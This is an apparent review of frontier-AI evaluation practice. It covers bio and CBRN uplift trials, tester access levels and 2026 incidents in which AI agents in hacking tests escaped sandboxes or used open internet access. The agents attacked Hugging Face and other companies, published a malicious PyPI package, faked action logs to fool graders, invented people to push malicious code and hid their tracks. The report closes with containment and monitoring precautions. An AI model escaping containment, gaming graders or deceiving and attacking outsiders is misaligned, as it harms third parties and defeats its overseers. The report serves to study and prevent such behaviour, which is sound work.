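Four people with the models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The group with models had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. People with models also tended to get further before they failed. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that the models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

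The trial's main weakness is that so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the success rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is reasonable evidence against a very large effect but poor evidence against a moderate one. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image to ask for help.

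The result also becomes outdated quickly. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reviewed the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate. These findings weaken the reassuring explanation that beginners failed only because nobody can learn laboratory skills from text.

METR (2026) notes that developers launched four new frontier models while the trial was running. The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of dedicated work, so no developer could repeat it for every release. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check how the results of quicker tests should be interpreted. This seems a good compromise as long as developers can still tighten safeguards after release, which they can't do once they have published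 a model's weights.

#### Trials on paper

Written plans are cheaper to test. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, some with an unreleased model and some without. Experts rated much of the model's teaching as equal to an expert's, but only the radiological plans improved enough to cross the study's threshold. The developer added safeguards in response, and the improvement no longer crossed the threshold when the test was repeated.

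That threshold was strict. The model had to raise scores by at least a tenth of the marking scale, both for people starting from nothing and for people revising an existing plan, and the result had to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that such severe corrections can hide real risks, and that in safety testing a missed danger is worse than a false alarm. Although a strict rule makes a positive result more convincing, it also makes a negative result weaker evidence that the model gives no dangerous help.

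This problem is worse in small trials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which 20 people spent five hours writing a plan with either the new model, Beam, or an existing one, Kimi K3. It concludes that neither model materially helps beginners, but acknowledges that individual submissions could change the averages substantially. Comparing two models also can't show how much either adds to an internet search.

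Uplift trials carry their own risks. A written trial can produce a collection of attack plans, and a laboratory trial teaches some participants useful skills. Before publishing, Hong and colleagues had biosecurity and national security experts assess the risks of doing so.

### How much access outside testers get

Many of these methods are available to outside testers only if the developer cooperates. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without saying in detail what that means. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels to make it more concrete:

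| Level | What testers can do with the model | What the developer tells them | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AL1** | Query it, read its reasoning, use helpful-only versions and switch classifiers off | Basic facts about training, the system's set-up and safeguards | At least 20 working days |
| **AL2** | Also fine-tune it, see the probabilities behind its answers and see how classifiers respond | Also detailed methods behind the developer's own tests | At least 20 working days |
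| **AL3** | Also inspect and change its internal workings, and test the classifiers directly | Also full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days |

They suggest AL1 for minor updates and low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in capability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the release depends on the result. They think developers could offer AL2 today. In practice, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

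A higher level is not necessarily more dangerous to the public. AL1 already includes helpful-only versions and the option to turn off classifiers, which are all a dishonest tester would need to get help with an attack. Much of what AL3 adds, such as a view of the model's internal workings, mainly endangers the developer's trade secrets and weights. The levels also do not specify whether an agent may use the internet, although this matters more to third parties than most of what the table covers.

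The settings that make a test more revealing therefore add very different amounts of risk. Running an agent 200 times instead of ten, inside a sandbox it cannot escape, can uncover rare successes with little risk to anyone else. Giving the same agent open internet access makes the test more realistic but also lets the agent attack real systems. The danger is greatest when testers combine settings, for instance by running an agent for a long time, over many attempts, with internet access and without classifiers. That combination is also closest to what a capable attacker would use, and tests with some of these settings reached real organisations in 2026.

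## Tests in 2026 that reached real companies and people

Between January and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all ran hacking tests in which agents acted against people and companies that had no part in the tests. All three had switched off the models' classifiers. OpenAI had tried to prevent internet access, Anthropic wrongly believed the agents had none, and AISI had granted it on purpose.

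### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's incident happened during a test on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. Each task gives the agent a software flaw, which it has to turn into a working attack and use to capture a flag. OpenAI ran each agent in its own sandbox without direct internet access, but the agents could install software through a shared internal service that held copies of public packages. They got out of their sandboxes through this service.

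The first signs of trouble came in May, during training rather than testing. An agent with a spreadsheet task needed files it couldn't reach, so it tried to break into the package service. A few days later, another agent left a note in the service asking others to upload a file it was missing. More agents found such notes and added their own, and by the end of the month some agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed the notes and the unauthorised internet access.

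On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator control of the package service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and found that the agents were using the service as a message board and as a route into the surrounding network. The on-call staff still advised that the run did not need to be stopped. The activity continued for another week, until the agents' heavy traffic made the service unavailable. OpenAI then took it offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incidents had not yet grasped the significance of the agents' messages to one another.

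By the next day, agents in the new runs had started exchanging messages again. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, later spent six days at OpenAI studying what these agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so most never used the message board. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined it.

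The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how their work would be graded. Many had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were looking for another way to pass. Within hours they had worked out what the flags were, but they had also read the published paper on ExploitGym and inferred from it that a grader would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this grader. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have passed just by submitting the flags.

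The agents were fairly well organised. One with a large budget sent out hundreds of assignments, and agents that took them on often passed parts of the work to others. Some agents ran experiments to help the rest, even though doing so was likely to ruin their chances on their own tasks. METR thinks the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, however long it ran. Some agents also learned to falsify the record of their actions. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts the researchers studied contained faked entries. All the ones they found were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning was about deceiving the automated grader, not people.

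The details are less certain than the overall picture. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the researchers had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read much of the material. This publicly available OpenAI model had taken part in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and could not rule out that it had misled them. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a different model, which OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and used only for internal research.

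Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of the live systems that process datasets for Hugging Face. They took credentials and a limited amount of internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Starting from one of these systems, they gained administrator-level access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. They also used an account belonging to a customer of another company, which OpenAI does not name, and broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing service. Modal's own platform was unaffected.

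Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It shut the agents out on 13 July and announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether OpenAI's own data was safe. On 19 July another alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were attacking OpenAI's internal systems. On 20 July, more than three weeks after the alert of 27 June, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

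OpenAI blames an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that drew other agents in. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has solved. These 198 make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. METR reports that ExploitGym's creators think 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked in the intended way, though a task that no model has solved may still be solvable.

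The more tokens OpenAI let an agent use, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and end up on the message board. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, but it gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had become more common over the training runs that contributed to the incident.

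### Anthropic and Irregular

OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began searching its own records for something similar. It looked at 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model might have reached the internet, and by the next day it had identified three incidents involving six runs. All happened in capture-the-flag challenges built by Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the connection was live. The instructions also set no limits on where the models could look for the flag.

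Claude Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage, in four runs of the same challenge. The invented company it was supposed to attack had the same name as a real company's website. When the model had trouble reaching the simulated target, it found and attacked the real company instead. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. According to Anthropic's longer assessment in September, the model also deleted records.

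Claude Mythos 5 caused the incident that worries Anthropic most. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account there, and at one point it was looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number so that it could get that address. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company that checks new packages for malicious code. The model used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

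An internal research model caused the third incident. It couldn't reach its simulated target either, so it scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's application. It later identified the company as real and unconnected with the exercise, and stopped.

In August, while collecting material for METR to examine, Anthropic found a fourth incident in a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* dates it to January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system. According to Anthropic, the model did so after it had been unable to abort its task. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from many kinds of tests and training. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents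 and nothing else as severe.

Nobody noticed any of this at the time, and the January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months. Anthropic could initially reach only two of the three companies in its July report, and neither had detected anything. Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have found the problem sooner by checking the connections before the tests or watching the runs live.

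Mistakes in setting up a sandbox may be fairly common. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from 31 August, describes a review of recent internal tests on models before release. The review found various configuration errors that models had used, though none led to a break-in elsewhere. It found no model that had broken through the company's own sandbox to reach outside systems.

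### AISI's test with open internet access

The AISI incident happened between 25 and 28 July, just after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI was comparing a new simulated network with an older one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. In 10 of those runs, AISI counted 19 actions that went beyond what the test permitted and targeted real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs.

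Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by an agent to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent looked up the project's maintainers, then invented several people to press one of them into accepting the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people to try to get them or their AI coding tools to run the contents.

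As in OpenAI's test, agents that were supposed to work separately found one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had set up. Later agents found the messages and acted on them.

The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI found no real-world harm, though it says some actions had limited effects in contained circumstances and the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases. This seems right, since careful people stopped the agent, and a more persuasive agent might find less careful people.

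AISI had no system for watching this kind of test as it ran. It discovered the activity on 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, much faster than at OpenAI or Anthropic, but the agents had already been acting against outsiders for up to three days.

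AISI had given the agents internet access for downloading tools, so they had not escaped from anything. It did not expect them to use that access against other people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It also had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone or to avoid deceiving people, because such instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with safety training.

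In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could solve the task only by going beyond the permitted scope. The error can't fully explain the agent's behavior, because the agent also acted against outsiders in runs where it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

### Smaller incidents outside hacking tests

On 9 October, Anthropic described some milder cases, from other tests and from its staff's own use of Claude, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It sorts them into four kinds: models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got at data that required a fee or an access token, and evaded the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic says the cases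 it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the break-ins.

In a test on 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, make up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and then carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved killing, and the model filled in its tip form. It wrote that it might have seen someone matching the description in the area, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out forms.

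The website marked the tip as spam, so it never reached detectives. The police first learned of it when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than 11 weeks later, and they called the delay unacceptable. In a statement quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), they said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and investigators.

The exercise was not a test of a dangerous capability, and nobody had asked the model to attack anything. Models can evidently affect outsiders even without being given a hacking task. But the consequences were far smaller than in the hacking tests, and a slightly longer list of forbidden actions might have prevented the incident.

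### What the causes had in common

| | OpenAI | Anthropic and Irregular | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internet access** | Blocked, but agents broke through | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| **Limits in the instructions** | Use only the specified flaw | None on where to look for the flag | No warning against targeting or deceiving outsiders |
| **Obstacles in the task** | Many tasks probably impossible | Simulated target out of reach in at least two incidents | Some runs appeared unsolvable within the rules |
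| **How the tester found out** | An internal alert, after Hugging Face had announced the break-in | A search of old records | A security alert during the test |
| **Delay** | Nine days from the break-in | Up to about seven months | Up to three days |

Only OpenAI's incident was strictly a containment failure, in which agents defeated a barrier meant to hold them. Anthropic's tests were meant to be cut off from the internet but weren't, and Anthropic believes its four incidents would not have happened if they had been. AISI had not wanted such a barrier. A stronger sandbox would have helped OpenAI, but it would have made no difference to AISI if it still allowed internet access.

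Blocked or unsolvable tasks played a part in all three sets of events. Some testers need harder tasks, but the harder a task is, the harder it is for its creators to check that it can be solved. An unsolvable task is also useless as a measurement, because an agent can only fail it or cheat. Removing such tasks would make tests safer and more accurate, but the problem also occurred in AISI runs where the agent had a legitimate solution, which suggests that it would not disappear.

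Clearer instructions would probably have helped with some models. When Anthropic replayed parts of Opus 4.7's attack with added clues that it was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. But OpenAI's agents had clear instructions to use only the specified flaw, and they discussed this rule at length and put a lot of effort into getting round it.

Late monitoring allowed the agents' actions to continue, though it did not cause them. OpenAI's case is unusual because the company had detected the activity. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. Staff had correctly traced it to agents in a hacking test but misjudged what it meant. OpenAI now says some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. More alerts would not have helped unless someone had been ready to stop the test.

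### How far the models were to blame

In July, Anthropic called its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the fault lay mostly in the test set-up and how people had run it, not in the model's dispositions. Because the models had false information about their situation and hacking tests often include realistic-looking targets, Anthropic thought it was arguably reasonable for them to assume the real companies were part of the exercise.

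In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this defence and said it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed based on what they wrote. It now found two faults in the models themselves: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, a tendency to keep pursuing the task even when this could cause harm.

Mythos 5 provides the best evidence for the change of view. Early in its run, it wrote that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet were real. It then decided that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026. Anthropic restarted the model from various points in the run and changed the evidence it saw. When the evidence showed more clearly that the environment was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed. It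 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the preceding run were much more likely to conclude that the outputs came from real systems.

The replays also weakened a July finding that had given Anthropic some comfort, that the research model stopped when it identified its target as real. When the company restarted that model from points in the same run, it usually kept attacking, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

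Some accounts still mainly blame the set-up. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, a report on the September findings, says that the cause was not a model deciding to break out, and that the models believed the false information they had received. The first claim is correct, since the connection was already open. The second is hard to reconcile with the behaviour of Opus 4.7, which recognised in all four runs that the company was real and mostly just assumed it was a permitted target.

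OpenAI accepts that its agents' behaviour was misaligned, meaning contrary to its intentions, but calls the circumstances rare. The evidence against the agents is stronger than in Anthropic's case. OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier to reach Hugging Face, and METR found that they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway because they thought the research would be useful to the whole group and tended to help what they called their peers. Some may have taken assignments from other agents for genuine instructions, since OpenAI had trained its models to collaborate in certain settings.

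AISI is more cautious, saying that its own design choices partly enabled the behaviour and that the evidence is mixed on when the agents knew they were acting in the real world. But it is hard to excuse an agent as merely confused about where it is when it invents people to vouch for its code and then edits its activity to look harmless.

Anthropic's September assessment says that Claude never tried to hide evidence or coordinate with other agents in the four incidents it covers. This reassurance does not extend to AISI's test, in which agents had done both and Mythos 5 was behind nearly all the unsanctioned actions.

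Anthropic's September account is more convincing than its July one. The testers' mistakes explain how agents got access to real companies, but not why most of the agents carried on despite signs that the companies were real. Checking the connections and correcting the instructions would be enough if the set-up alone were at fault, but if the models are also inclined to carry on, testers have to expect an agent to misuse any access they leave open.

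### Why the rates don't apply to ordinary use

Anthropic's first review found unauthorised break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. The second rate is nearly 5,000 times the first, although Mythos 5 was also involved in one of the incidents in Anthropic's review. Neither rate is a good estimate of how often a model would take such actions when working for an ordinary user.

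Anthropic counted every run in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, across many models and tests. Some of those runs may never have offered a working connection, or any reason to use one. The incident rate would be higher if Anthropic had counted only runs in which the connection was open and the intended target was out of reach. Anthropic may also have undercounted incidents. The first search missed one, and a monitor that reads models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in because the model's insistence that everything was simulated would have misled it.

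AISI's rate comes from a small sample. Even if the runs were independent, nine out of 43 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 35%. They weren't fully independent, because they had similar tasks and some agents picked up accounts and messages that earlier ones had left. The dependence was much stronger at OpenAI, where hundreds of agents joined an attack after reading about it on the message board, so it would be misleading to count those 700 agents as having made 700 separate decisions to attack a company. In Anthropic's case, four of the six runs attacked the same company because of a coincidence of names.

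All these models were also working under conditions that most users never create. They had instructions to hack something, no classifiers, many hours and sometimes no legitimate way to succeed. In later preliminary experiments with ExploitGym, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model compromised systems outside its task could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the instructions and surrounding software of OpenAI's released coding product. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth.

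Anthropic built a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. In the simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This is reasonable evidence that the newer models behave better in that situation. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what they would do to a real company.

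The rate in ordinary use is probably much lower, but unlikely to be zero. The October report includes cases from Anthropic's everyday work, and a model can meet an obstacle and look for a way round it in tasks that don't involve hacking. Released models also complete far more tasks than test models do, so even a very low rate could produce a noticeable number of incidents. The test results may be a better guide to deliberate misuse, because a criminal who gets past the safeguards and sets a group of agents on a difficult target would recreate many of the test conditions.

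## Precautions for tests of agents

AISI, Anthropic and OpenAI all stopped some of their work after the incidents, changed their procedures, and then restarted most of it. Anthropic paused hacking tests of its unreleased models by outside testers and, more briefly, its own tests. It also paused some riskier parts of its training for several weeks to harden its sandboxes and introduce live monitoring, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. AISI suspended its highest-risk hacking tests, and on 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing.

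Governments also published guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, sets out ten voluntary practices. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) followed a month later and concentrates on tests with reduced safeguards. The advice overlaps heavily, and most of it is ordinary computer security applied to an AI agent instead of a human user.

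Suppose a developer wants to know whether a new model can break into a simulated company network. The developer plans 10,000 runs across many tasks, with the classifiers off.

### Deciding which hazards the test needs

Before building anything, the testers list every setting that adds risk and write down what they couldn't measure without it. If they can't name anything, they drop the setting. NIST, NSA and CISA similarly advise limiting an agent's access to what its task requires. The Australian guidance adds that testers should work out beforehand how an agent could misuse each tool, permission or connection.

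This exercise separates the causes of the 2026 incidents fairly well. All three organisations needed the classifiers off, because a classifier blocks the hacking they were trying to measure. Agents with more tokens were more likely to probe OpenAI's sandboxes, but the tests needed large token budgets too, because a determined attacker would pay for them.

The other main causes didn't help the tests measure ability. An agent can't show its ability on a task that has no solution. Anthropic and Irregular meant their tests to be offline, so checking the connection would have made the tests safer without changing their difficulty. Live monitoring doesn't reduce an agent's skill, and neither does a rule against attacking outsiders when the agent has simulated targets to attack.

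The need for realism therefore excuses only part of what went wrong, though an important part, since ordinary classifiers would probably have blocked Anthropic's worst incidents. Testers who switch these classifiers off need another safeguard to replace them.

### The dispute over internet access

Internet access is harder to classify, because a real attacker would have it and an offline test may underestimate the model.

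Testers can restore much of what an offline agent lacks by installing common tools in advance, supplying stored copies of websites, or using an allowlist, a list of the only addresses the agent may contact. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a strict allowlist where possible, with all traffic passing through a monitored gateway. OpenAI now bars its high-risk runs from reaching the internet, either directly or through another system. If a task needs web content, the run may use only a service that holds cached copies.

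Even with these substitutes, the agent can't search freely for something nobody anticipated, rent a server, open an account or try to deceive a real person. Criminals do these things, so a test that leaves them out misses part of the model's ability to attack. But they are also the actions most likely to harm third parties. Testers could use simulated websites and people instead, but the model might recognise them as fake and behave differently.

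Open internet access can also make a result less accurate, because a model that finds the answer online gets credit for an attack it may not be able to carry out. OpenAI says that most of the cheating it sees in training involves finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of the code. Its agents also attacked Hugging Face to get help passing a test. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its hacking evaluations.

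The case for live access is therefore weak for most tests. It is stronger for tests specifically of how a model uses outside services, but few of the developer's 10,000 runs would need to test that.

All three organisations have moved in this direction. AISI wants a reason before it grants access. In August, Anthropic told its testing partners to keep the internet off by default. It said it would consider exceptions for unreleased models if it and the partner could reliably detect and stop runs that went out of scope. In October, when it disclosed the milder incidents on government and other websites, Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

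### Letting permission expire

AISI's decision to allow internet access may have been right for earlier models. AISI admits that it should have revisited the decision sooner as models improved.

Permission to use a hazardous setting should therefore expire as models become more capable. The simplest way to do this is to approve a setting for one model and require a new approval for the next. Reviewing permissions at fixed dates would be a weaker precaution. If the length of hacking task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, a permission reviewed once a year could cover models that complete tasks nearly six times as long as those the reviewers had in mind.

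The rule should apply to a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, because a newer model isn't necessarily better behaved. AISI found in September that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install, more often in simulations than the company's earlier models did. Anthropic's newer models had behaved better than its older ones in a simulation of a similar attack, so testers can't assume that newer models will behave either better or worse.

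AISI says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, and that risks now appear earlier, during development. An approval process that begins shortly before release would miss the internal training and testing in which OpenAI's agents first reached the internet.

### Confirming that the task can be solved

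Next, someone checks that each task can be solved. The best evidence is that a person or a program has already solved it by the intended route, in the same environment that the agent will use. The testers should also confirm at the start of each run that the target is switched on and reachable, since the agent can't solve the task if the target is down.

Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other ways to finish when the intended way is blocked. AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable as intended. OpenAI traced much of its own incident to tasks that no model had ever solved, but its published plan doesn't include a comparable check for tests.

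Worked solutions to the hardest tasks can be expensive to produce, and some interesting problems don't have one yet. Testers could give such tasks only to models with fewer tools and stronger isolation, and leave them out of large runs with persistent agents.

Faulty tasks are common even where people have looked for them. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt its review process. It flagged more than 10% of the task sets then in use, for problems ranging from broken tasks to rewards a model could earn by cheating. Human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in training longer.

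The tasks a model is trained on probably affect how it behaves when a test task goes wrong. To study this, Anthropic trained a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on. In later simulations, the model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other companies' systems. The same model misbehaved less before this training, as did several of Anthropic's public models. This is a good reason to repair training tasks as well as test tasks, although the experiment doesn't establish what caused the incidents at Anthropic. The company regards faulty training as only one likely contributor.

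### Stating the scope as instructions

The developer then writes the agent's instructions, which should list the targets, the actions the agent may take against them and the parts of the network it may use. Anthropic asks partners to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as descriptions, such as "You do not have internet access".

The wording matters if the testers are mistaken and the sandbox has a working connection. An agent that has read the description then has reason to think that any website it reaches is simulated. The instruction applies whether or not the connection works. It also applies if the agent realises the testers' mistake, because they have told it what they want and not just what they believe.

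The instructions should also tell the agent how to stop and report that it is stuck, so that it has an acceptable way to fail. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system after it was unable to abort its task. Letting the agent stop wouldn't make the test less informative if it had truly run out of ideas, but testers would have to make sure that the agent didn't give up too early.

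A written scope also gives monitors and reviewers something to compare the agent's actions with. Reviewers can usually recognise without one that an attempt to deceive a stranger is a problem, but in less obvious cases, whether an action is a problem depends on what the testers asked for.

Instructions can't be the main protection. OpenAI's agents understood the limits on their task and worked around them, and *Securing AI testing environments* warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. Good instructions can still reduce how often an agent tests the other protections.

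### Isolating the environment and checking the isolation

Isolation limits the damage when an agent does not follow its instructions. AISI now works on the principle that containment should hold even if the model tries to cross its boundaries. Anthropic's rules allow the sandbox to connect only to the service that runs the model, and require the keys for that service to stay outside the sandbox. OpenAI requires high-risk runs to use virtual machines, simulated computers that separate the agent's programs from the physical computer.

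Testers also need to isolate agents from one another. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend using each machine once and then discarding it, and limiting how agents can communicate. Without these precautions, one run can affect the next. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in a shared service, and used it to regain administrator control there. Using a fresh machine for each run would also improve the measurement, since a run can't cleanly measure a model's ability if the agent starts with another agent's work.

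#### Checking before the run

A description of the sandbox is not evidence that it works. Anthropic and Irregular were both wrong about the internet connection, and they would have found out by trying to open an outside website from inside the sandbox. Anthropic now wants its partners to verify the configuration before every evaluation.

It also recommends that they have the model look for weaknesses. The model first reads the configuration and then tries to escape, under instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. People supervise closely, internet access stays off, and ideally a second sandbox surrounds the first. This test is itself hazardous, but it is short and everyone expects an escape attempt. NIST, NSA and CISA add that testers should use AI for such checks only where an agent that went beyond its scope could not harm critical systems.

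One successful check is not enough. OpenAI points out that gaps can appear later through human error or through several apparently unrelated changes over days or weeks, so it is building tools that use its models to test its research systems regularly.

Checks matter even more after an incident. The day after OpenAI's hacking tests resumed, agents reached the internet through a different weakness in its repaired package service. The repair had fixed the flaws OpenAI knew about but had not established that the service as a whole could contain the agents. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend, as a separate practice, that testers verify and strengthen containment before they let agents resume.

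### Watching the run and stopping it

Once the 10,000 runs begin, live monitoring limits how long a mistake can last. Anthropic has built a classifier that looks for aggressive attempts to probe or escape the test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person.

This resolves much of the apparent conflict between safety and realism. The classifiers on a public model block hacking, which is what the test measures. The new classifier is meant to block attempts to leave the test. The agent can therefore attack the simulated company freely, provided the classifier can distinguish those attacks from attempts to leave.

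OpenAI's new procedure relies more on people. Its monitors read the agents' reasoning and actions and are meant to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign. The most serious alerts go to someone on call at any hour. In June, the on-call staff let a run continue although they had traced an alert to the agents in it. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they can't conclusively establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

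Half an hour is short compared with the nearly 13 hours that OpenAI's agents took to gain control across several groups of Hugging Face's servers. But Claude Mythos 5's malicious package was available for only an hour, and 15 systems installed it in that time. Actions that can do harm quickly therefore need to be blocked automatically, while people decide the less urgent or more ambiguous cases. OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test if nobody answered an alert.

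Monitoring can produce false alarms. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1% of the 10,000 runs, the staff would have about 100 false alarms to investigate and might start to dismiss real ones, as some of Anthropic's reviewers did with warnings about faulty tasks. Better instructions and working tasks also reduce false alarms, because they give the agents fewer reasons to behave strangely.

Stopping a test can also be harder than expected. OpenAI began shutting down its hacking test on 20 July. On 23 July it reported that every job using the family of models mainly responsible had stopped, and on 29 July it found and stopped one more version that was still running. It is now building tools to stop all the work of a given kind of agent or test at once. *Securing AI testing environments* advises organisations to try out their emergency shutdown before an incident, to find any systems it fails to reach.

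Testers may not be able to rely on this kind of monitoring for long. It usually depends on one model reading another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Testers should therefore also watch things that don't depend on an agent's account of itself, such as network traffic, since unusual traffic alerted AISI to its own incident.

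### Reviewing the records and telling those affected

Someone should still review the records afterwards, because a live monitor will miss things. The review also makes the results more trustworthy, because it can catch flags obtained by cheating, which should not count as successful attacks. Before July, Anthropic had watched some high-risk tests as they ran, but for most it reviewed only a sample of the records. AISI combined automated scanning with reading by experts in its investigation. It later released Transect, a tool that helps people follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record.

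Testers should record near-misses as well as harm. NIST, NSA and CISA define a near-miss as an event that did not become an incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. The first note that an OpenAI agent left for other agents harmed nobody, but it revealed a channel that hundreds of agents later used to organise an attack.

If a run has affected anyone outside the test, the testers tell them, so that they can change stolen passwords, remove malicious code and look for further damage. The people affected may not know that anything has happened. Neither of the companies that Anthropic first managed to reach had noticed the break-ins. AISI told GitHub, which hosted the project its agent had targeted, before publishing its report. The two worked together to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the users it had contacted.

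Contact can help the tester as well. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face about some credentials that its agents had collected. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to a break-in to its own systems, which helped both companies see that they were investigating the same event. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend that testers set up a channel through which outsiders who notice a problem first can report it.

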